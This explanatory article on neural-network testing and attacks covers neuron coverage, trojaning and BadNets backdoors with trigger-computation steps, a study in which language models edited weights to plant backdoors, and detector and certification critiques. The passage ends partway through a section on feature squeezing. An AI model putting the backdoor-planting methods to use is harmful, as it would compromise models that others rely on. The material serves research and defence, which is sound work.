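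DeepXplore can also help find corrupted training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, then trained one model on this corrupted set and another on the clean data. They generated images that the clean model classified as 9 and the corrupted model classified as 1. They identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images by searching for the training images most similar to the generated ones. The method requires a model trained on clean data, which a defender may not have.

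### Is neuron coverage a good guide to errors?

Pei and colleagues' results suggest that the coverage term does little to help find errors. They ran DeepXplore on digits three times with the term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0). Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse and so less likely to repeat the same underlying fault.

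DeepXplore's measure of diversity is weak, though. It is the average L1 distance between each new image and its seed, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. When only lighting can change, that distance reflects little more than the change in brightness. The 7 to 30% increase in diversity that DeepXplore reports could simply mean that the images were brighter or darker than before.

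In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link between coverage and errors. To raise coverage, they added a term to the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks that spreads activity more evenly across neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight models, then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that caused errors, one for each combination of model, attack and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

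Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural, and it could push a model's answers towards a single class. In one test with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the model to label 45% of the images as 8s, the digit that normally activated the most neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubted that more coverage is always a sensible aim. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture with both would cover both neurons, so the test set might never include a vehicle on its own.

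These results are better evidence that coverage is unreliable than that it is harmful. Most of the correlations were weak. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the new term rose from zero to 100,000, but any search will find fewer errors if most of the weight is on another objective. Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote that they did not claim neuron coverage was useless.

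*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. In an experiment described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-driven tool DeepHunter was less effective than plain PGD, and retraining on DeepHunter's tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the models.

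In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language models. They added two kinds of altered text to a set of ordinary test sentences. Some alterations were harmless, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow", while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", changed the model's answer. The second kind raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the first, averaged over neuron coverage and several related measures. Most of the gain in coverage therefore came from the text being new, whether or not it caused an error. Guiding the search by coverage produced slightly more adversarial examples, 4.56% more according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The measures did better at tracking how varied a test set was, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations on one test of diversity and 30 of 33 on another.

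Defenders of coverage reply that the critics are using the wrong yardstick. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less of the program than a broad set of tests that exposes none. They would judge coverage measures against many kinds of fault, including developers' mistakes in a model's code. They also credit measures based on a threshold with a useful property that a proposed successor to neuron coverage lacks: adding a test can never lower the score. (Neuron coverage has this property only under the "at least one" definition.)

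The dispute over coverage remains open. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, found no agreement on how to evaluate coverage measures and too little research on whether coverage improves the search for new inputs. The dispute matters little for DeepXplore's use as an attack, because the terms that make the models disagree produce the errors, and they work without the coverage term.

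### Why disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong

If an input has exactly one correct answer and two models disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. Pei and colleagues labeled the images for retraining by majority vote, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right than a single model.

That assumption can fail from the start, because DeepXplore requires only that the models agree on the seed. Suppose all three misclassify a sloppy 7 as a 1, and a change of lighting leads one of them to classify it correctly. DeepXplore would save the image as an error, and the vote would label it a 1. If all three kept making the same mistake, DeepXplore would find nothing. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely for models that different people built and trained independently, but models trained on the same data could well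 make some of the same mistakes.

An input may also have several acceptable answers or none. Two driving networks can choose slightly different steering angles that are both safe. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest, they found that many of the road images had turned completely white but kept their original labels. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a blank image, so we learn little about either network when they disagree on one.

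Researchers who use these images to test a detector can avoid part of the problem by starting from labelled images and comparing the model's answer with the original label instead of the vote. Someone still has to check that the alteration hasn't changed what the image shows.

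## How does a trojaning attack put a hidden trigger into a model?

Unlike DeepXplore, a trojaning attack changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has downloaded a published model and can read and change all its weights, but has none of its training or test data. Developers often share a model while keeping the data private. The attacker alters the model and republishes it. In one hypothetical scenario, a company publishes a network for self-driving vehicles, and an attacker republishes a version that makes the vehicle do a U-turn whenever a particular sign stands at the roadside.

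The main example is VGG-FACE, a public face-recognition network that matches a photograph to one of 2,622 people. The trojaned version still recognises the actors A.J. Buckley and Abigail Breslin in ordinary photographs. Adding a small semi-transparent stamp to Breslin's picture makes the network identify her as Buckley. It also identifies Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott as Buckley in stamped pictures, though neither was in its training data. The original network had matched those two to other people, with 33% and 5% confidence.

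### Computing the trigger

The attack has three stages. First, the attacker chooses the shape and position of the trigger, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and one neuron in a middle layer of the network. Gradient descent then fills the outline with colours that strongly excite this neuron. It minimises

cost = (v − f_n(x))²,

where f_n(x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and v is a high target value. At each step the attacker sets the gradient to zero outside the outline, much as DeepXplore's rectangle rule does outside its block. In the paper's illustration, a plain logo gives the neuron a value of 0.1 and the coloured logo gives it a value of 10.

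Some neurons barely respond to the pixels inside the outline, so the choice of neuron matters. In one test, the computed trigger raised the activation of a well-connected neuron from 0 to 107 but left that of a randomly chosen one at 0. The finished attack worked on 91.6% of stamped images with the first neuron and on 47.4% with the second.

### Rebuilding training data and retraining

In the second stage, the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. For each of the 2,622 people, the attacker starts from an average of many public face photographs and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network identifies it as that person with high confidence. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person, but Liu and colleagues report that networks retrained on such images are about as accurate as networks retrained on the real training images.

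The third stage is retraining. Each substitute image appears twice, once plain with its own label and once with the trigger stamped on it and the label "A.J. Buckley". The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, which saves time. The stamped copies strengthen the link from the neuron to Buckley's label. The plain copies weaken other links to that label, so that the network doesn't start labeling unstamped photographs as Buckley.

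In the paper's illustration, the weight linking the neuron to Buckley's label rises from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the neuron feeds directly into Buckley's score. Its contribution to the score then rises from 5 to 10 on a stamped image, where the neuron's value is 10, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 on an image where its value is 0.1.

### Why simpler methods worked poorly

An attacker might prefer a real company's logo to a computed pattern because it looks more natural. Liu and colleagues found that this hardly worked, since an arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly and none strongly. In the illustration, the plain logo brings the neuron only to 0.1, so the neuron would need a weight of 100 to add 10 to Buckley's score. Any ordinary photograph that brought the neuron to 1 would then add 100. In one attempt, Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker had some of the training data, found the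 neurons that responded most to a given logo, and increased their weights. Accuracy on normal images fell from 78% to 65%, and the logo worked on only 64% of stamped images.

They also tried computing a trigger that raises the output for Buckley directly, rather than through an inner neuron. This leaves no later layers to retrain, so it is much like using an adversarial patch against an unmodified network. It worked on 18.7% of stamped images from the network's original dataset, compared with 100% for a trigger computed from an inner neuron.

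Another attempt used incremental training, which teaches an existing model something new while trying to preserve what it already does. Liu and colleagues trained the network on stamped photographs from a different public dataset, without the substitute images. The trigger then worked on 99% of stamped photographs from that dataset but on only 36% of those from the original one, so testing it only on outside photographs would have made the attack look almost perfect. Incremental training makes small changes to the weights, which were enough for people the network hadn't learned to recognise, because it had no strong answer for them. For people it had learned to recognise, the old links outweighed the new ones, and it often still gave the right name.

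### Results on five applications

Liu and colleagues trojaned five networks. In the table, "original data" comes from the dataset supplied with each model, and "outside data" comes from elsewhere.

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy on normal data, before and after | Success on stamped original data | Success on stamped outside data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Logo covering 7% of the image | 78.0%, 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
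| Speech recognition | Noise covering 10% of the spectrogram | 99.0%, 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Age recognition | Stamp covering 7% of the image | 55.8%, 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Judging a sentence's attitude | Five words out of 64 | 79.0%, 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.7 hours |
| Driving in a simulator | Roadside billboard | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.7 hours |

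The paper's detailed results show that the lower accuracies belong to the trojaned models, although its text attributes them to the original ones. On average, the four classifiers lost 2.35 percentage points of accuracy on normal data. Their triggers worked on 96.58% of stamped original data and 97.15% of stamped outside data.

These averages leave out the driving network, which outputs a steering angle instead of a class. Its squared error was 0.018 on normal roads, the same as before the attack, and rose to 0.393 when the billboard was in view. The simulated car then turned right and went off the track.

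The running times are for a laptop without a graphics processor. The paper states that the attack can trojan a very complex model within a day, but its own figures for face recognition add up to more than three and a half days, and slides by Liu and colleagues give "several days". Making substitute images took nearly all of that time, at about two minutes for each of the 2,622 people. Computing the trigger took less than 13 minutes.

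A less noticeable stamp generally worked less well. A stamp covering 4% of the photograph worked on 71.5% of original faces and lowered normal accuracy by 22.8 points, while one covering 10% worked on all of them with no measurable loss of accuracy. An opaque square worked on 98.8% of original faces, a 30% transparent square on 86.8%, and a 70% transparent square on only 36.2%. The paper lists the logo in the main face-recognition result as 70% transparent, but the same result appears in a comparison of shapes where the square scored 86.8%, which matches the 30% transparent square, so the logo was probably 30% transparent too.

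### BadNets and other ways to plant a backdoor

The BadNets attack poisons the training data with mislabelled images stamped with a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a trigger or rebuild any data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes that the attacker controls the training, for example because a customer has paid an outside company to do it.

One trigger in BadNets was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The researchers tried all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another, and in every case at least 99.9% of the images with the pixel received the attacker's label. Another backdoor made a network read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. It worked on 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and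 photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets and the trojaning attack both train a model on stamped images with false labels. The main difference is that a BadNets attacker needs the training data and control of the training, while a trojaning attacker needs only the finished model. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a newer backdoor attack, uses BadNets as its example of poisoning and the trojaning attack as its example of tampering with weights, which makes the two seem less alike than they are.

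Attackers can now change a finished model without training it. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five large language models to edit the weights of other networks directly. The language models had no example data and could not run the target network or compute its gradients. All five planted a working backdoor in a small digit classifier, with a white 3-by-3 square as the trigger. GPT-6 Astra changed six of roughly 235,000 parameters, which raised the trigger's success rate from 0.58% to 100% while accuracy on normal digits stayed at 94.99%.

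GPT-6 Astra was also the only editor to succeed on all three networks in the study. Its backdoors reduced normal accuracy from 91.96% to 90.53% in a photograph classifier and from 94.79% to 94.50% in a news classifier. Wang and colleagues tested only the edited models they had, so their results don't show how often a new request would succeed. But the white square and the single bright pixel show that a backdoor can have an arbitrary trigger, so the trouble Liu and colleagues had with logos was a limitation of their methods.

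### Triggers that are not patches

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe stamping with the formula

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where δ is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it. For a white stamp with 30% transparency, the mask value is 0.7, so a background pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76.

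The same formula covers triggers that spread over the whole image. In a "blend" attack, the mask has the same value everywhere, at most 0.2, which lays a faint cartoon or random pattern over the image. Other attacks warp the image slightly, add what looks like a reflection in glass, or apply an Instagram filter.

Tao and colleagues sort these triggers by what limits them. Patches change a limited number of pixels, an L0 limit. Warping has an L2 limit, and blends and reflections have an L∞ limit. For filters and styles, the limit applies to features that a network extracts from the image, because the pixels can change a great deal. A backdoor trigger therefore isn't always content-based in the NIC paper's sense. A faint random pattern under an L∞ limit looks more like the noise from a gradient-based attack than like a stamp, and a detector's results on stamps may not carry over to it.

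A trigger can also be a visual style. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on 250 sunset pictures and a sample of ordinary training images, so that it could redraw any picture to look as if it was taken at sunset. The generator, which the attacker keeps secret, changes the pixels differently in each picture, so a defender has no fixed pattern to find.

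When sunset images with false labels were added to the training data, the network learned a shortcut. A simple filter that turned pictures purplish triggered the backdoor just as well, and an existing tool for inspecting models could find it. Cheng and colleagues therefore generated images that contained the shortcut, gave them their correct labels and trained the network again. They repeated this until the network relied on subtler features of the style. Like BadNets, the attack requires the attacker to have the training data and control the training.

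### Why a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor

An accuracy test on ordinary images never sets off the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues assume that the customer accepts a model if it reaches a required accuracy on images the attacker has never seen. Their digit classifiers would pass easily, since the single-pixel backdoors raised the error rate on normal digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, and some lowered it slightly.

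Accuracy broken down by class can show a larger drop than the average does. When the trigger for the stop-sign backdoor was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on normal signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who could compare the model with one without the backdoor might notice the larger drop, but it would not reveal its cause.

An attacker can also hide the loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues added the public dataset that users would probably test the model on to their retraining data. The trojaned face network then scored 79.6% on that dataset, 1.6 points above the original, although the trigger's success on stamped original faces fell to 67.2%. For VGG16, accuracy rose by 2.7 points and the trigger still worked on 99% of stamped original images. They point out that such models are overfitted to the public data and not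 necessarily better on new images, but a user who compared published models by their scores on that dataset could still choose the trojaned one.

Testing with stamped images would work only if the user could guess the stamp. A 5-by-5 square of black and white pixels has about 33.5 million possible patterns, even in one fixed position.

Adapting a model to a new task doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of normal signs, slightly more than a network adapted from a model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it was right only 61.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

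### How a backdoor differs from an ordinary weakness

Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who plants a backdoor, by contrast, chooses the model's answer and has much more control over the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested how much their trigger's effect depends on tampering with the network. They adapted a clean age-recognition network and a trojaned one to recognise gender instead, then stamped the trigger on the test images. The trojaned network's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 56.0%, while the clean network's fell only from 76.7% to 74.8%.

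A backdoor can also require a secret key, so that only the person who planted it can use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs backdoors of this kind and contrasts them with natural adversarial examples, which anyone can potentially exploit. It proves that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor undetectably, even when the honest training method is guaranteed to produce a model without adversarial examples.

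Clean models can also have weaknesses that work much like planted triggers. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 such weaknesses, which they call natural backdoors. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels on a 224-by-224 image made a clean VGG16 assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to one chosen class. The planted trigger they compared it with covered five times the area. In a clean model that classifies film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. If a backdoor must be something a person added, these weaknesses are adversarial patches and their textual equivalent. Tao and colleagues call both planted and natural weaknesses backdoors because an attacker can exploit either.

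The model's behaviour alone may therefore not be enough to tell the two apart. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender can't distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature of the training data without making assumptions about that data. A user who discovers that a small sticker makes the model identify every face as Buckley's needs other evidence, such as a trusted copy of the original network. If the sticker has little effect on that copy, someone has probably tampered with the user's model.

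## Why were most defences built against small gradient-guided changes?

Ma and colleagues surveyed detectors in 2019 and found it unclear whether most could catch DeepXplore's images or a trojan trigger, because nobody had tested them on either. One of their examples was SafetyNet, whose developers had tested it only on FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. Many detector papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the same family of attacks, though a few also test other kinds.

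### Which attacks do recent detector papers test?

Several recent detectors build on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes it to recognise altered photographs of faces. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leave the model unchanged and compare each image with a set of text descriptions. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) flags an image when two measures of similarity lead to different labels.

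Other detectors work differently. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates 51 statistics from the image alone, while *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in batches instead of one at a time. *AdvScan* (2026) measures the hardware's power use, and *GraphRectify* (2026) describes a way to transfer a detector from one network to another.

| Paper | Date | Attacks with a small distance | Other attacks |
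|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | April 2025 | FGSM, BIM, PGD and five related attacks, on faces only | None |
| Li and Shoukry | October 2025 | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner; the set-up also lists AutoAttack | None |
| Yang and colleagues | December 2025 | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images | "Visual jailbreak" images with no distance limit |
| Krakover and colleagues | June 2026 | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, AutoAttack, Square | None |
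| Zhou and colleagues | June 2026 | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, an adaptive PGD, and further L0, L1 and L2 attacks | None |
| *AdvScan* | June 2026 | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | None |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | October 2026 | PGD, FGSM with momentum, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack | Flow, which uses gradients to warp the image |
| *GraphRectify* | October 2026 | FGSM, PGD and two stronger attacks, all adapted to the detector | None |

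The table covers only eight papers, and several came from a search for PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack by name, so it can't show how common wider testing is. It does show that narrow testing is still in use. None of the papers lists a change of lighting, a patch or a trojan trigger among its attacks.

A long list of attacks can also have little variety. All eight of Zhang and colleagues' attacks use gradients, and most are variations on FGSM. Square uses only the model's outputs, not gradients, but its changes stay within an L∞ limit, so it still fits the NIC paper's formula for a gradient-based attack.

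Some recent work tests defences against more than small gradient-guided changes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares the outputs of several vision models in a car. The researchers printed an altered stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the sign fooled the model that locates objects, but a second model still found it, and the detector flagged the mismatch. This was a single demonstration with one sign. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests a defence on patches and textures as well as on imperceptible changes.

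Researchers also study patches and backdoors separately. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting patches, cites more than a dozen earlier patch defences and contrasts patches with the norm-bounded changes of "digital attacks". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) surveys another large group of defences. This separation partly explains the gap that Ma and colleagues noticed. People do build detectors for content changes, but they are often not the people who build detectors for small gradient-guided changes, and researchers don't always test their detectors on both.

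### A limit that a program can check

Interest in small changes began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change people could hardly see was enough to fool a leading image classifier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the later work to that result. It counts well over fifty defence papers with nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε under some distance measure.

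These rules are popular partly because they determine the correct label for each altered image. If ε is small enough that no change within it can turn a 7 into another digit, every altered image keeps the original's label. A program can then generate and label test images without human review. Running a 40-step attack on each of 60,000 training digits produces 2.4 million altered images in one pass through the data. A computer can quickly check that each one stays within ε, but asking people whether each one still looks like the same digit would be impractical.

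A program can check DeepXplore's lighting rule just as easily, but the rule doesn't protect the label by itself, since brightening turned the earlier scan into a blank white square. Limiting a sticker's size doesn't protect the label either, because the sticker may cover the part of a digit that identifies it.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the distance limit was meant by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. The toy problem turned out to be harder to evaluate than they had hoped. Calculating a network's exact robustness within an L0, L2 or L∞ limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large network. Researchers usually run an attack instead, but it may fail only because it was too weak.

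### Adversarial training

A limit on distance also gives developers something to train against. In adversarial training, they train the network on altered images with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image, J for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change within the limit that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on images with those changes.

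The inner part can be solved exactly for the four-pixel classifier from earlier, because FGSM finds the worst L∞ change for a linear model. With ε = 0.1, the score for the 7 falls from 0.4 to −0.4, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.91. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to reduce the loss of 0.51, while adversarial training would adjust them to reduce the loss of 0.91. The worst change always lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that tell the digits apart without being large.

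Deep networks have no such shortcut, so developers approximate the maximum with an attack such as PGD. This makes training take much more computation, because a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient computations for each batch of images before each weight update.

The limit is essential to the formula because without it, the worst change would be to replace the 7 with a picture of a 3, and the network would learn to call that picture a 7. The limit doesn't have to be a distance and could instead be a range of rotations, but the developer must choose it before training. Ma and colleagues criticise adversarial training because it requires knowing the likely attacks in advance and may not help against new ones. The colour shifts described earlier, which defeated a network trained against small L∞ changes, support their point.

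### Certificates, including some for brightness

An attack can reveal an error in a network, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the network's answer. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, an L∞ change of size ε moves the score by at most 8ε. The score starts at 0.4, so no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the label.

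Randomised smoothing provides certificates for much larger networks. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 99% of all possible noisy copies would get the label 7. Then no change with an L2 size below about 1.16 can alter the result. In practice the 99% is estimated from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

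Some detectors also come with proofs. Li and Shoukry prove that their detector catches any attack that would change the label, as long as the classes are far enough apart and the attack shifts the network's internal description of the image by only a limited amount. In their tests with PGD at an L∞ limit of 2/255, the detector caught every attack on the 3,345 CIFAR-10 images that met the conditions, but only 42% of attacks on the others. On Tiny-ImageNet, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions. A sticker could easily shift the internal description by more than the proof allows.

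A guarantee about false alarms doesn't require assuming a limit on the attacker. Zhou and colleagues prove that their test flags a clean batch with a probability of at most 5%, or another level the user sets. The proof depends only on what clean images look like, so it doesn't guarantee that the test will catch any particular attack.

Certificates can cover more than small distances, because a developer can describe some content changes just as precisely. Suppose an attacker brightens the four-pixel image by adding the same amount to every pixel, capped at 1. However much the attacker adds, the score never falls below 0.3, so the label stays at 7. For darkening, the proof holds up to a shift of 0.2, where the earlier lighting attack reached the boundary. But the brightening proof also covers a completely white image. A certificate guarantees only that the label doesn't change, so a person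 still has to decide which changes to the image should change the label.

AI2, a verifier from 2018, proves properties of this kind for deep networks. It starts with a set of images and calculates, layer by layer, a region that must contain every result the network could produce from them. If the final region lies entirely within one class, every image in the set gets the same label. The network may still give them all the same label when the region crosses into another class, because the region can include results the network never produces.

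The AI2 paper applies its method to a different kind of brightening from DeepXplore's, in which pixels already close to white may each rise by a different amount, up to full white, while the rest stay the same. PatchCleanser certifies predictions against patches up to a chosen size. Each method needs an exact definition of the allowed changes. That is feasible when one number or one rectangle describes the changes, but nobody has a formula for every picture that a person would still read as a 7.

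### Shared attacks and a leaderboard

Researchers can share tools once they agree on a few distance measures. Krakover and colleagues took all seven of their attacks from torchattacks, a public library, and set the L∞ limit to 8/255 wherever an attack needed one. *GraphRectify* uses the same limit. A researcher can run such a test in an afternoon and compare the result with earlier papers, but there is no equally standard test for changes such as dirt on a lens.

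AutoAttack combines four attacks, three of which use gradients, and the user doesn't need to tune it. It is the basis of *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, which has evaluated more than 120 models. The leaderboard covers L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and "common corruptions" such as fog and changes in brightness. These corruptions look similar to content-based attacks, but they are fixed in advance rather than chosen to fool a particular model.

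Researchers have worked most on defending against small gradient-guided changes, but the problem is far from solved for large photographs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues as the leader on CIFAR-10 as of June 2026, and a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues as the leader on ImageNet. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison from July 2026, robust ImageNet models classified 26% to 64% of images correctly under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255. They classified 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.58% for the best ordinary model. Small colour photographs with an L2 limit are much easier, and one model scored 87.28% under attack and 95.51% without it.

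Shared attacks can make a detector look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed procedure for making adversarial examples produces images with a consistent statistical pattern. A defender who sees those images in advance can learn the pattern, but an adaptive attacker, who responds to the defence, doesn't have to reproduce it.

### Why hiding the gradient didn't work

An obvious defence against attackers who follow gradients is to make the gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. Some methods train the network to have gradients close to zero, while others add a step with no useful gradient to the calculation.

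Suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image as it is. But the classifier is no safer, because rounding doesn't change the altered image from before, (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7), which still gets a score of −0.4. To find it, the attacker only has to calculate the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input, then take the usual FGSM step.

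In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this trick and others to defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. When a defence used random changes to confuse the attacker, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

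Researchers had already found other weaknesses in masking. Defensive distillation, an early masking method, makes the network so confident that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. Multiplying the four-pixel classifier's score by 100 has a similar effect, because the probability of a 7 gets so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the problem by using the logits, which still change when the pixels do. An attacker can also ignore the masked gradients and make adversarial examples on a substitute model.

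Gradient masking often shows up in a paper's own results. An attacker who can read the model's weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence that the stronger attack got stuck. By their count, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. RobustBench now restricts which models it admits to exclude defences that only obstruct gradient-based attacks.

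Researchers had to keep working on small, bounded changes for longer because so many apparent solutions turned out to be wrong.

### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly don't need to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes less skill than calculating a subtle pattern and works under any lighting. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, but couldn't find a convincing one.

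Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the limit on the size of changes is dropped. They used a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and that nobody had broken within that limit. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels near it alone, the digits remained easy to read, but the classifier got every one wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random place and angle. This required no access to the weights, and the median number of attempts before the classifier made an error was six.

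An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary images make this easier. In *VanillaBench*, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model was right 99.44% of the time, while models trained for L∞ robustness reached at most about 94%. An attacker would need about 180 images on average to find an error in the first model, but only about 17 in a robust model with 94% accuracy.

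The paper includes Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on this point. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM finds an error for almost any image on an undefended network, and the same altered image often fools other models. In his view, developers should estimate how often they will face an attacker and choose a model accordingly. In the paper's example, an adversarially trained model is a better choice than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks of the kind it was trained for.

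Researchers usually justify the distance limit as the simplest unsolved case. An attacker who can make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes can't be secure against that attacker. Goodfellow adds that studying small changes can be useful basic research even without an immediate security benefit.

The first argument is sound, and the ImageNet scores show that the simple case is still unsolved. But the argument shows only that resisting small changes is necessary against an attacker who can edit individual pixels, not that it is sufficient. A person with a sticker may not be able to do that. Gilmer and colleagues also observe that the most successful methods train directly on the distance limit used to score them, and that the resulting robustness hasn't carried over to other kinds of attack. A good score on the bounded problem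 is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand changes in lighting or stickers.

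## Why can a detector built for small changes miss a change of content?

A detector doesn't have the right answer to compare with the classifier's, so it has to rely on an indirect sign. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) note in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* that many defences look for some characteristic of the altered images. Researchers mostly found these characteristics by studying small gradient-guided changes, and an image altered by a sticker or a change of lighting may not have them.

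Ma and colleagues compared NIC with detectors based on feature squeezing, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and denoisers. Each relies on a different sign of an attack, so each should miss different attacks. A content change should sometimes be easier to catch than faint noise.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answer for an image with its answers for simplified copies of the same image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reasoned that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that the spare detail gives attackers room to work. Simplifying an ordinary image should barely change the answer, while simplifying an adversarial example should destroy the attacker's noise and change the answer back. The detector works in four steps:

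1. Run the classifier on the image x to get its class probabilities, F(x).
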